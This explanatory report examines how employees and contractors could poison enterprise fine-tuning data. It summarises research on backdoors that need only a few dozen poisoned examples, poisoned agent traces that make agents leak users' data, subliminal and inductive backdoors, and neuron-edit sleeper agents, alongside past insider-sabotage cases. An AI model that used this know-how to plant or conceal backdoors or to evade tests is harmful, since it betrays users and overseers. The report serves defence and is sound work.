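# Protecting enterprise fine-tuning data from poisoning by insiders

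## How companies fine-tune models and who can alter the data

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a task or an organization. A company might train a general model on its own support tickets, contracts or code so that the model uses the company's terms and follows its rules. Employees and contractors prepare most of this data. They poison it if they deliberately add, change or remove examples so that the model learns something its owner did not intend. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that poisoning fine-tuning data usually requires inside access because the data is mostly private. They suspect that AI developers, who know well that outsiders try to poison public web data, underestimate the risk from their own staff.

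A hypothetical company with 5,000 employees, including contractors, is fine-tuning a model to draft replies to customers. The training set holds 20,000 examples, and 60 employees can alter it. Someone has poisoned 50 of the examples, or 0.25% of the set. Poisoning this few examples can be enough to change what a model does.

### What the model learns from

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with the answer the company wants, such as a customer's question about a late parcel and a good reply. The training program compares the model's prediction for each word of the answer with the actual word, then adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the written answer more probable. The program does not check whether the answer is right, so it trains the model toward whatever answer the example contains.

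To create preference data, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reproduces a training pipeline that uses this data. In that pipeline, developers use the comparisons to train a second model that scores answers, and then train the language model to earn high scores. Someone tampering with this data can reverse what a comparison teaches by moving the mark to the other answer, without writing any text.

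Low-rank adapters let engineers carry out either kind of training with fewer computing resources and store the result in less space. Engineers leave a large table of weights, W, unchanged and train two thin tables, B and A. The model then computes with W plus their product, BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8 (the width of the thin tables), B and A together hold 65,536, about 0.4% as many. Staff can quickly copy the resulting small file, swap it for another or attach it to a model, so it also needs protection.

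### From raw material to release

Collection often begins with records that employees made for other purposes. Atlassian, a software company, drew on wiki pages, chat data, customer feedback, Slack queries and developer documentation for its *Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark* (2025). Atlassian built that set to test models, but a fine-tuning set could come from the same sources. The data engineers who write the scripts that gather such records can change what gets collected, and so can anyone who edits a wiki page or closes a ticket before the script runs. At the invented company, 60 people can alter the training set itself, but thousands may be able to alter its sources.

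Where no suitable records exist, subject experts create them. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, follows a team building a chatbot for consultations on teaching. Recording real consultations raised ethical concerns, and the recorded conversations did not resemble the way people talk to a chatbot, so the team collected more than 130 simulated dialogues instead. Each dialogue is therefore nearly 1% of the set. The team also used augmentation, which generates new examples from existing ones and can copy an error in the original into them. The collected conversations also served as reference answers for evaluating the model, and the experts helped write the evaluation criteria. This overlap is sensible when expertise is scarce, but it means that a dishonest expert could influence both the training data and the evaluation.

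Labelers then write answers or mark preferences, and many of them are contractors. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build their models, reports that Meta screened labelers for Llama 2 with tests of grammar, reading comprehension, writing style, the handling of sensitive topics and the grading of answers. These tests measure skill and would not identify a skilled person with bad intentions. Meta also asked annotators to write the prompts themselves, which gives one person control of both the prompt and the answer in an example.

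Companies increasingly use software to label their data. Atlassian had GPT-4o label most of its data and used a model to judge the quality of the labels. Human experts then reviewed a subset of the items with low confidence scores. In a setup like this, an example with a high confidence score can reach the final dataset without anyone reading it. The automated account that runs the labeling job writes more labels than any employee, and anyone who can edit its instructions can change labels in bulk.

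Data engineers who clean the data have similar reach. Their scripts correct grammar, remove duplicates and discard what looks like noise, so changing one rule can rewrite or delete thousands of examples. Deleting examples to mislead the model is also poisoning. However, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that almost all research concerns insertion or substitution.

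The cleaned set then sits in storage, where system administrators can often overwrite files even if they have no role in the project. This access is one reason *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with the FBI and allied agencies, advises organizations to protect data against insiders from the moment they take it in.

Machine-learning engineers choose the dataset version, settings and starting model for training. Where the training happens determines what else they can access. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by their access. Some can only insert training data, some can edit the weights directly, some distribute a tampered adapter, and some can only upload data to an outside provider's fine-tuning service and observe the results. Most of the research assumes an attacker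 who can only insert training data. A company's own engineer may have several of these kinds of access at once, so data-only experiments can understate what that engineer could do.

Evaluators run the finished model against test questions. Someone who can edit the questions can control which problems the tests miss. A release engineer or administrator then moves the approved weights or adapter to the location the product loads them from. Banerjee and Aarne worry that an attacker could replace the approved model at this point with one poisoned elsewhere. Inspecting the dataset would not reveal the swap.

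After a model is released, customers' ratings and corrections may become training data for the next round. NSA therefore asks that user feedback meet the same security standards as the original training data.

AI agents can edit files or start jobs at any of these steps, using permissions that an employee has delegated to them. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust describes organizations granting agents broad and often persistent permissions. A list of the 60 people with access would not include these agents. If an agent works under an employee's login, the log may show only the employee's name.

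### Three things poisoning can do

The crudest result is general degradation, where the invented company's model would write worse replies to everyone. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that ordinary performance measures usually expose it because the drop is large. But poor quality is weak evidence of sabotage, since an honest team can damage its own model. Li and colleagues found that even entirely benign fine-tuning examples can weaken a model's safety training.

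A steady bias changes one kind of answer without affecting general quality. For example, a model might recommend a particular supplier whenever a customer asks for advice. Banerjee and Aarne consider this kind of bias fairly easy to detect when it is political, since it shows up whenever testers ask about the subject. Testers know what to ask about politics, but a company may have no test that involves suppliers.

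A backdoor is unwanted behavior that a model shows only in response to a trigger, which can be a word, phrase or situation. Early triggers were odd strings of characters. Li and colleagues describe later ones that consist of long templates, themes or the language of the request, and they suggest thinking of a trigger as a pattern of conditions instead of a password. Researchers measure a backdoor's attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs with the trigger that produce the unwanted behavior, and the model's performance on ordinary inputs. A successful backdoor has a high attack success rate and almost no effect on ordinary performance. This is why OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, warns that backdoors are hard to test for.

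For a backdoor to work, its trigger must also appear in the model's input after release. NIST says that backdoor attacks on classification models require control of both the training data and the test inputs. An employee who can alter the training data and use the finished product has both. If customers would type the trigger anyway, the attacker doesn't need to enter it.

### What an insider has

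An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or partner who has or had authorized access to the organization's systems or data. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, also counts people who only have knowledge of the organization's resources. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on personnel security and AI, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider more narrowly, as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and they would extend the definition to AI systems. They also note that Britain's authority on personnel security moved from a narrow definition to a broad one in 2023. The difference matters when reading statistics, because all 60 people at the invented company are insiders under the broad definition, but perhaps only one is under the narrow definition.

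Martin and Mercer attribute insiders' advantage to the trust placed in them, their legitimate access, their understanding of the organization and its security, and sometimes their authority over others. In fine-tuning, insiders understand the filters, the tests and the schedule. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker with internal access can study the filtering algorithms and craft examples to pass them. They are writing about the largest AI developers, but the same is true of any company whose staff can read its data-cleaning scripts.

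Someone who knows when a dataset will be copied can time a false edit to avoid correction. Wikipedia, for example, publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times, and a vandal who edits a page shortly before one can get a false passage into the copy before volunteers correct it. The NSA guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. An employee who knows which evening the training set freezes can time an edit the same way. Editing the data is also the employee's job, so a poisoned edit arrives among hundreds of proper ones.

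Security researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker knows the whole system, including its data and model, and black-box when the attacker knows almost nothing about it. NIST describes white-box assumptions as very strong. They are more realistic for insiders, though few would meet them in full. For example, a labeling contractor knows the guidelines but may know nothing about the filters, and an administrator may be able to overwrite every file without knowing what a convincing training example looks like.

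Haber separates malicious insider incidents from negligent ones and from those in which an outsider has taken over an account. At the invented company, a contractor with a grudge might plant false answers, an engineer might merge an outdated refund policy by mistake, and a thief might upload a file using a stolen password. Only the engineer's error is not poisoning, because poisoning requires intent. The thief has an employee's access but, at first, little of the employee's knowledge. CISA adds collusion, in which an insider works with someone outside. All of these can look alike in the change log. Rex Booth, security chief at the identity company SailPoint, told SecureWorld that it is "incredibly difficult" to tell malice, error and a compromised account apart when the credentials are legitimate. Official advice does not yet fully address AI agents. CISA revised its insider-threat guide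 in September 2026, but Infosecurity Magazine reported that the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive.

### Four ways to score a detector

The same four numbers describe how well a detector works, whether a company is screening examples or watching employees. A spam filter that checks 1,000 emails, 20 of them spam, illustrates all four. The base rate, or how common real cases are, is 2%. The filter flags 18 of the 20 spam emails, so its recall, the share of real cases it flags, is 90%. It also flags 49 of the 980 legitimate emails, a false-positive rate of 5%. Of the 67 flagged emails, 18 are spam, so precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, is only 27%.

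The general relation is:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 emails were spam. The same filter would flag 180 of them along with 40 legitimate messages, and its precision would rise to 82% even though the filter had not improved. Precision measured in a test with many real cases is therefore a poor guide to precision in a workplace with few.

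In the hypothetical company's training set, 0.25% of the examples are poisoned. If a single employee is responsible, the base rate of poisoners is 1.7% among the 60 people with access and 0.02% among all 5,000 employees, about 83 times lower.

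## What a small number of poisoned examples can do

At the hypothetical company, the training set contains 50 poisoned examples and 19,950 honest ones. The effect of the poisoned examples depends on what the model learns from honest examples of the same situation. If 400 examples state the refund deadline and an employee falsifies 50 of them, the model sees seven correct deadlines for every wrong one and will mostly learn the correct one. But if the employee instead writes 50 examples that pair an unwanted reply with an unusual phrase found nowhere else in the set, there are no honest examples of how to answer a customer who uses that phrase, and so nothing that directly counteracts the poisoned ones.

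The training calculation also favors such a pattern. For each word of a written answer, the training program pushes up the model's score for that word with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A word with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.99, about 20 times as strong as the 0.05 push for a word with a probability of 0.95. Routine replies soon become predictable and produce weak pushes, but poisoned replies keep producing strong ones until the model has learned them. Because the poisoned replies all push the same way, their effects add up. Scores on ordinary tests barely change because the questions don't contain the phrase.

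### The number matters more than the percentage

A larger training set may not dilute the poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Their largest experiments concerned pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and gave larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned documents were meant to implant a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to do this, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

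The fine-tuning experiments are closer to the hypothetical company's situation. The team took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters that normally refuses harmful requests, and trained it to comply with them when a trigger was present. The poisoned examples were shuffled into training sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the model trained on each set once. The team ran each setting about five times and highlighted the median. The attack success rate depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data grew a hundredfold.

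They then fitted an equation to the results, in which n is the size of the training set and k is the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

As k grows, 0.86^k shrinks toward zero, and n raised to a power near zero is close to 1 whatever n is. The size of the set therefore stops mattering once there are enough poisoned examples. Putting numbers into the equation gives these success rates:

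| Poisoned examples | Set of 1,000 | Set of 20,000 | Set of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 10% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 53% | 49% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

Dilution helps a little when there are only 10 or 20 poisoned examples, but it makes almost no difference at 50, the number in the hypothetical company's set. By the same equation, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000.

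The equation describes a trend but is unreliable for any single model. The success rate it predicts cannot exceed 86%, yet one of the team's own models, trained with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Souly and colleagues also warn that many other equations would fit the same data.

The researchers repeated the work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a larger commercial model, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The model needed more poisoned examples than Llama did before it complied with harmful requests. The team could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains models. In a second task, the trigger made the model answer in German instead of English. With sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. There is less evidence for the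 largest set because the team could afford only one run for most of the poisoned-example counts they tried.

The counts for harmful requests leave out some of the data the backdoor relied on. For every poisoned example, the team also included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. If a company's own data contains few refusals, 50 poisoned examples might produce a backdoor that also activates without the trigger.

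### Training settings change the number

The number of poisoned examples needed is near-constant across dataset sizes when the training settings stay the same. It changes with the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the model's weights. In the German task, with 1,000 examples, Souly and colleagues lowered OpenAI's learning-rate setting from 16 to 1, and the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90. Llama also required more of them at lower rates. The same 50 examples could therefore succeed in one training run and fail in the next. A labeling contractor probably doesn't know the learning rate, which a machine-learning engineer chooses.

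The timing of poisoned examples also matters. The attack on Llama worked best when they were spread evenly through training. With a constant learning rate, placing 100 or more at the very end also worked well, but 20 did not. Many teams lower the learning rate steadily during training, and when Souly and colleagues did so, late poisoning failed because the final adjustments to the model were so small. When the poisoned examples came first, continued training on clean data almost eliminated the backdoor after 100,000 examples. The team's account of early poisoning in shorter runs is inconsistent. They report in the text that 20 examples were enough, but in a figure caption they describe early poisoning as mostly ineffective.

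Most insiders can do little to exploit the order of training examples. Training programs usually shuffle the data, so edits made the evening before the dataset is frozen end up scattered through the run. Only someone who controls the training script could choose where they appear.

The density of poisoned examples in each batch also had an effect. Training programs process examples in batches and adjust the model's weights once per batch. In further pretraining experiments, models needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. If so, the number of examples is partly a proxy for the number of adjustments, and fewer distinct poisoned examples might be enough when a company trains on its data three times. Their fine-tuning runs used a single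 pass, so they did not test this.

### What ordinary tests show

Souly and colleagues gave standard tests to the Llama model with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000. It refused every harmful request that lacked the trigger, and it stayed safe on 93% of requests containing a phrase that merely resembled it. They compared its scores with those of the original model and of one that they had fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples:

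| Test | Original | Fine-tuned, clean | Fine-tuned, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier science questions, correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| Harder science questions, correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| Physical common sense, correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

Fine-tuning did more visible damage than poisoning. Scores dropped partly because the fine-tuned models tended to explain an answer when the test required a letter. The poisoned model beat the clean one on all three tests of knowledge and reasoning, possibly because its training data was more varied, so an evaluator who expected sabotage to lower scores would have suspected the clean one. After fine-tuning, the poisoned model refused more harmless requests that sounded dangerous, but so did the clean one, and with 100 questions per test, a 10-point gap is weak evidence.

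### Where the claim about numbers stops

The claim is well supported for simple backdoors in sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, a range that includes the hypothetical company's 20,000. If the company doubled its set with clean data, the poisoned share would fall from 0.25% to 0.125%, but the attack would work about as well. The lower share would also make the poisoned examples harder to find.

Poisoned examples are harder to hide in a small dataset. The team that built the teaching chatbot collected a little over 130 dialogues. Fifty poisoned ones would be more than a third of those, and a single reviewer could read the whole set in a few days. Needing only a fixed number of examples helps an attacker most when the dataset is too large for anyone to read.

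The claim also covers only the behaviors the team tried. Anthropic notes in its summary of the project that producing gibberish is a low-stakes behavior and that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass safety training. The Llama backdoor in the fine-tuning experiments did bypass safety training, but those experiments do not address code. Banerjee distinguishes these basic backdoors from "sophisticated secret loyalties", in which a model would covertly serve someone's interests across many situations, and nobody has shown that 50 or 250 examples could teach a model to do that.

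A steady bias might also follow a different rule, because honest examples on the same subject usually counteract it. If an employee wants the model to recommend one supplier, the number of poisoned examples needed should depend on how many honest recommendations the dataset contains. Souly and colleagues did not test biases of this kind.

### Larger models usually learn the poison faster

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each training set held 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. The researchers fine-tuned the models with low-rank adapters, as many companies do, and made five passes through the data.

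The team tested three kinds of poison: helpful answers to harmful requests, hostile answers about the politician Joe Biden, and a backdoor that made the model write insecure code if the request gave a particular year. They scored each model's behavior from 0 to 1 and measured how far the score rose during fine-tuning. Based on their regression, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an additional rise of about 0.15 for harmful answers, 0.09 for political bias, and 0.06 for the code backdoor, though the last was not statistically significant (p = 0.129).

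Google's Gemma-2 was the one family whose larger versions appeared less vulnerable, possibly because its smallest version was unusually easy to poison. Without Gemma-2, the trend toward greater vulnerability in larger models was significant after five passes for all three kinds of poison. A company that moves to a larger model for better replies should not expect more resistance to poisoning, although size alone does not determine vulnerability, as the Gemma-2 results show.

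Because every set was the same size, this experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their percentage. It does show how much the target behavior matters. Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned four commercial GPT models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached almost the maximum score for political bias. But only GPT-4o mini learned the code backdoor, and only to a moderate degree, even after five passes through 100 poisoned examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not learn it, although it had learned to switch to German from 50 to 90 examples.

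The clean data may explain part of this difference. The political poison was mixed with passages from books, from which the model could learn little about Biden. The code backdoor was mixed with requests for similar programs with secure answers. Only the year distinguished these requests from the poisoned ones, so the model had to learn to respond differently to nearly identical requests. Most company datasets cover a narrow field, so they may contain more clean examples that resemble the poisoned ones and counteract them than a set of book passages does.

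Bowen and colleagues meant the political experiment to represent a company that collects one-sided articles by accident. A biased model is therefore not proof that someone sabotaged the training data.

### Poisoned records for agents

A backdoor can make an agent take harmful actions, not just give bad answers as a chatbot would. Companies train agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent observed and what it did next. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned traces so that an agent would leak a user's confidential information when a trigger appeared in a web page or a tool's output.

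Boisvert and colleagues tested models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters in two standard environments. In one, an agent serves a shop's customers by calling software tools, and the clean training data came to about 4,000 traces. In the other, an agent carries out tasks on websites. When an attacker could edit the traces directly, poisoning as few as 2% of them (80 in a set of 4,000) made the agent leak information in more than 80% of the tests with the trigger. The hypothetical company's data engineers and labelers have this kind of access, although the researchers had an outside data supplier in mind.

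Their second attack required no access to the dataset. Companies often collect traces by recording a strong model as it performs tasks. The researchers planted instructions in the environment where the strong model worked. The model followed them, and its bad actions entered the training data looking like genuine records. With 5% of the shop traces poisoned this way, the agent leaked information in every test with the trigger. With 2.3% of the website traces poisoned, it leaked information in 92% of tests with the trigger. Inside a company, the equivalent attacker might be an employee who maintains an internal tool or website that the agent visits and who is not on any list of people with access to training data.

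The poisoned agents also completed more of their tasks. After training on traces from the poisoned environment, the shop agent's completion rate rose from 23% to 44%, and the website agent's rose from 0.6% to 16%. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this improvement disguises the attack. However, they compared the agents with the model before any fine-tuning, so the gain reflects the benefit of thousands of useful traces. Finding out whether the poison reduced performance would require a comparison with an agent trained only on clean traces. The practical danger remains, because a manager who sees task completion double has little reason to investigate.

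In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) extend the concern to coding agents, describing how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead an agent to run an attacker's commands on the machine where it works. Coding agents often have permission to execute the code they write, and on an engineer's laptop an attacker's commands could reach the company's source code and passwords.

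A backdoor in a coding model can also work without a trigger phrase. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports a test by a researcher at a security company, who trained models to repair security flaws. The models did this correctly in every project, but in one project, which they recognized from its file paths and coding style, they also added an extra line that was harmless in the test. This kind of trigger would be useful to an insider because colleagues would set it off during normal work. However, the researcher controlled the entire training process, so the test does not show whether a few poisoned examples in someone else's dataset would have been enough.

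### Harmful data that looks harmless

In the experiments described so far, a careful reader of a poisoned example would usually have seen something wrong with it, such as a dangerous answer, a sudden change of language or a leak of private data. Two results from 2025 show that poisoned examples don't always have such visible signs.

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same original model on 10,000 of the lists. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. A model with broadly harmful tendencies also passed them on through numbers, even after the researchers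 had removed numbers with sinister associations.

The effect depends on the two models sharing a starting point. Changing a model's weights to give it a trait also slightly changes everything else it writes, including lists of numbers. When a copy with the same original weights is trained to imitate those lists, its weights move in a similar direction, and it acquires the trait too. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this mathematically for a single small adjustment to the weights. The trait generally did not transfer between models built from different base models.

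This matters to companies that have one model write or label the training data for another. Someone who could swap the model producing the data, or change its hidden instructions, might influence thousands of examples without leaving anything a reviewer would object to. But this would require both models to share the same base, which a company can avoid by choosing models from different families. In the experiment, every training example came from the model with the trait, so the result is not evidence that 50 such examples among 20,000 would have any effect.

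The second result depends on what a model already knows. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on about 90 biographical details, each harmless and none unique to one person. Together, the details matched Adolf Hitler, and the model adopted his persona and gave harmful answers on other subjects.

The same team created inductive backdoors, whose trigger and bad behavior are both absent from the training data. They trained a model on the goals of the Terminator in the later films, where the character protects people. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, its answers matched the goals of the killer Terminator in that film. The model made this connection using what it had already learned about the series. Searching the dataset for the trigger or for malicious answers would therefore turn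 up nothing.

Inductive backdoors require no shared base model and no access beyond the data, but the model must already have knowledge that points clearly to the behavior the attacker wants. Famous characters meet this condition, but a company's internal refund rules probably don't. An attacker would also have to predict how the model will generalize, which in practice means experimenting on a copy of it. An engineer with access to the base model could do that more easily than a contractor who sees only a labeling screen.

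### Attacks that need more than the data

An insider who can change the model itself does not need poisoned examples. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that make up a model, could give a capable agent a hidden backdoor. It also reports that advanced AI agents could spot the unusual edits. At the hypothetical company, machine-learning engineers could carry out this attack, as could administrators who can overwrite the stored weights, but most of the 60 people who can alter the training set could not.

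In their third attack, Boisvert and colleagues planted a backdoor in a base model and then fine-tuned the model on clean traces. The backdoor mostly survived. Whoever selects or downloads the company's starting model could introduce such a backdoor, and so could an outsider who publishes a tampered model.

Even the data-only experiments gave the attacker advantages that an employee may lack. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the people who wrote the poison also ran the training, knew its settings and could try dozens of combinations. A labeler might get one attempt without knowing the learning rate, and colleagues might read, correct or delete some of the 50 examples before training. The measured success rates therefore apply to poison that reaches the training run intact. Souly and colleagues also note that there has been less research on how feasible it is to poison fine-tuning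 data through contractors than on how feasible it is to poison the public web.

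## What past cases of insider sabotage show

The poisoning experiments measure what tampered data does to a model, but researchers did the tampering, so evidence about employees who damage their own employer has to come from real incidents. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 such incidents that took place in the United States between 1996 and 2002. The study was a joint project of the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security program at Carnegie Mellon University.

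The team found its cases in news archives, court databases and the Secret Service's own files on computer fraud. They read court records and investigative reports, interviewed people at 25 companies and 39 police or prosecutors' offices, and answered several hundred questions about each incident. They worked backward from the damage to when the insider first had the idea. Their percentages leave out cases where they could not establish the answer.

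All 49 insiders were current or former employees or contractors who deliberately misused computer access, mainly to harm the organization or a particular person. The researchers left out insiders who were mainly after money or information. Of the affected organizations, 63% were in information and telecommunications. Of the 46 whose size was known, 19 had 100 employees or fewer, and only two were in the same size range as the hypothetical company, which has 5,000 employees.

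### Most saboteurs had already left

At the time of the incident, 59% of the insiders were former staff or contractors. Employers had fired about half of those, and most of the rest had resigned. Of all the insiders, 86% had held technical jobs, and 90% had received administrator or other privileged access when hired.

Only 43% of the insiders still had authorized access when they attacked. In another 26% of cases the employer had failed to disable the insider's access, and in the remaining 31% the employer had disabled it but the insider got in anyway. A third of the insiders used somebody else's login, and a fifth used an unauthorized account they had created. One software engineer had left a connection to work open at home. The company disabled his access just before firing him, but that only blocked new connections, so he went home and deleted critical manufacturing files through the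 open one.

Most of the attacks took little skill. In 61% of cases the insider relied on simple methods such as ordinary user commands.

### Grievances and warning signs

Most of the insiders (85%) held a grievance, nearly always about work, and 84% acted at least partly out of revenge. A specific event or series of events set off 92% of the attacks. The most common trigger was losing their job (47%), followed by a dispute with the employer (20%) and a demotion or transfer (13%).

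Before the incidents, 80% of the insiders had behaved in ways that caused concern, including lateness, absence, arguments with coworkers and poor work. Many people who never harm their employer also do these things. Keeney and colleagues had no comparison group of such people, so the 80% figure does not show whether these behaviors can predict sabotage.

In 31% of cases, someone else, usually a coworker, knew about the insider's plans, intentions or activities. One former network manager, angry about a stopped severance check, told a former coworker that he had secret ways into the network and would use them to take it down. He then did so, stopping the company's interstate and foreign communications for two and a half days. The coworker had not reported the threat, and the company's vice president of information services first heard of it on a conference call with the researchers.

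Some insiders commit sabotage for reasons other than anger. To hide that he was missing his own deadlines, one man with an excellent reputation cut cables and reformatted disks to make the test servers fail. A colleague watching for resentment would have had no reason to suspect him.

### How employers found out

People usually discovered sabotage because something had visibly gone wrong. An irregularity in the system or its information revealed 63% of the incidents, and a system failure revealed 42%, with some overlap. People outside the security staff detected 71% of the incidents, and customers were among those who noticed in 24%.

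System logs helped identify the insider in 70% of cases, but 76% of the insiders had tried to hide their identity or their actions. Logs are good evidence only if the people whose actions they record cannot alter them. One insider fixed a network failure, then planted a destructive program and a false log entry showing that his supervisor had downloaded it.

### How grievance, sanctions and access combine

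The percentages describe the cases one feature at a time. In *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) tried to show how those features interact. They built a system dynamics model from the 30 cases with enough information. This kind of model is a diagram of causes and effects in which an effect can strengthen its own cause.

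The sequence begins when a company lets a technician run its network alone or keep personal files on its servers. The more freedom he gets, the more he expects. Then he loses that freedom, for example because a new supervisor enforces the rules. He becomes resentful, argues with colleagues or stops turning up on time, and his manager responds with a reprimand, a demotion or restricted access. The sanction may end the bad behavior, or it may deepen his resentment and lead to worse behavior and further sanctions. Moore and colleagues think the outcome depends largely on the person's predispositions.

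Meanwhile, the technician may be collecting access paths, which are ways to reach an important system. The company can disable only the paths it knows about, and it can lose track of them over time. For example, a manager gives a developer the administrator password without recording it, then leaves the company. When the developer is fired, nobody thinks to change the password. In these 30 cases, 75% of the insiders also created hidden paths on purpose. A hidden path makes preparations harder to see, which may encourage a cautious insider to go further.

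Moore and colleagues describe a cycle they call the "trust trap." Managers who trust their staff may let monitoring lapse, so they notice fewer warning signs. They take the lack of warning signs as proof that the risk is low, and trust their staff even more.

One case from the 2005 study combined several of these elements. A system administrator at a defense manufacturer, angry that his role had shrunk, moved the company's production software onto a single server and bullied a coworker into handing over the only backup tapes. After the company fired him for mistreating his colleagues, a program he had hidden earlier deleted the last copy of the software. The company put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

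The figures behind the model are limited evidence. All 30 insiders had unmet expectations, and 97% had experienced a stressful event, but these events included poor performance reviews and deaths in the family, which most employees go through at some point. Moore and colleagues report that 97% of their insiders had caused concern beforehand, compared with 80% of the full set of 49, perhaps because fuller files record more odd behavior. They warn that comparisons of cases like these cannot be generalized with confidence, and that their suggested countermeasures rest on expert opinion because the files rarely showed what worked.

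The model's account of access probably applies to fine-tuning better than its account of resentment, because it does not depend on the insider's motive. At the hypothetical company, an engineer who has moved to another team may still know the password for the automated labeling account. She would then be a 61st person able to alter the training set, and she would not be on the company's list.

### A kill switch in Ohio

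The recent conviction of Davis Lu, a former software developer at an Ohio company, closely fits the older pattern. The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025), citing local reporting, identifies the company as the power-management firm Eaton. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Formerly Employed by Ohio Company Convicted of Damaging Source Code*, Lu began sabotaging its systems after a 2018 reorganization reduced his responsibilities and access. He crashed servers with code he wrote, deleted coworkers' profile files and created a "kill switch" that would lock out all users if the company disabled his account.

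The U.S. Department of Justice's *Software developer charged with damaging the computer system of a Cleveland company* summarizes an indictment that describes how production servers crashed in August 2019 and staff looking for the cause found unauthorized code. A kill switch went off 36 days after the crash and affected thousands of users around the world. The company had found one piece of sabotage but did not remove the rest in time. The same could happen to a team that finds one batch of poisoned examples and stops looking.

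Official accounts differ on what set off the kill switch. Some say the company had terminated Lu. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* says the company had placed him on leave, which fits better with the October 2019 end date the department gives for his employment. A jury convicted him in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison that August. The department put the company's losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

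Like a backdoor in a model, the kill switch did nothing until a particular condition was met. But Lu had named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory" (the company's list of user accounts), and anyone who opened the file could read what it did. A backdoor learned in fine-tuning is spread across a model's weights, so it can't be found by reading code. The kill switch was also obvious once it triggered because it locked everyone out, whereas a backdoor in a chatbot could activate repeatedly and look each time like one odd reply.

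### An accusation of disrupted training

The alleged sabotage by a former intern at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, is closer to fine-tuning. The company dismissed him in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with a model training task. A later company notice accused him of tampering with code to disrupt a research project because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources, according to the South China Morning Post. ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan and a public apology. Local media, citing an unnamed company source, reported that he had repeatedly denied wrongdoing.

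Almost all the public details come from ByteDance, which was a party to the lawsuit and had reasons to describe the damage in different ways. It publicly called rumors of 8,000 disrupted processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars exaggerated, but said in its disciplinary notice that the tampering had wasted significant resources. These statements could both be true, since ByteDance's position was that the interference affected a research initiative but no official projects (TechNode, 2024).

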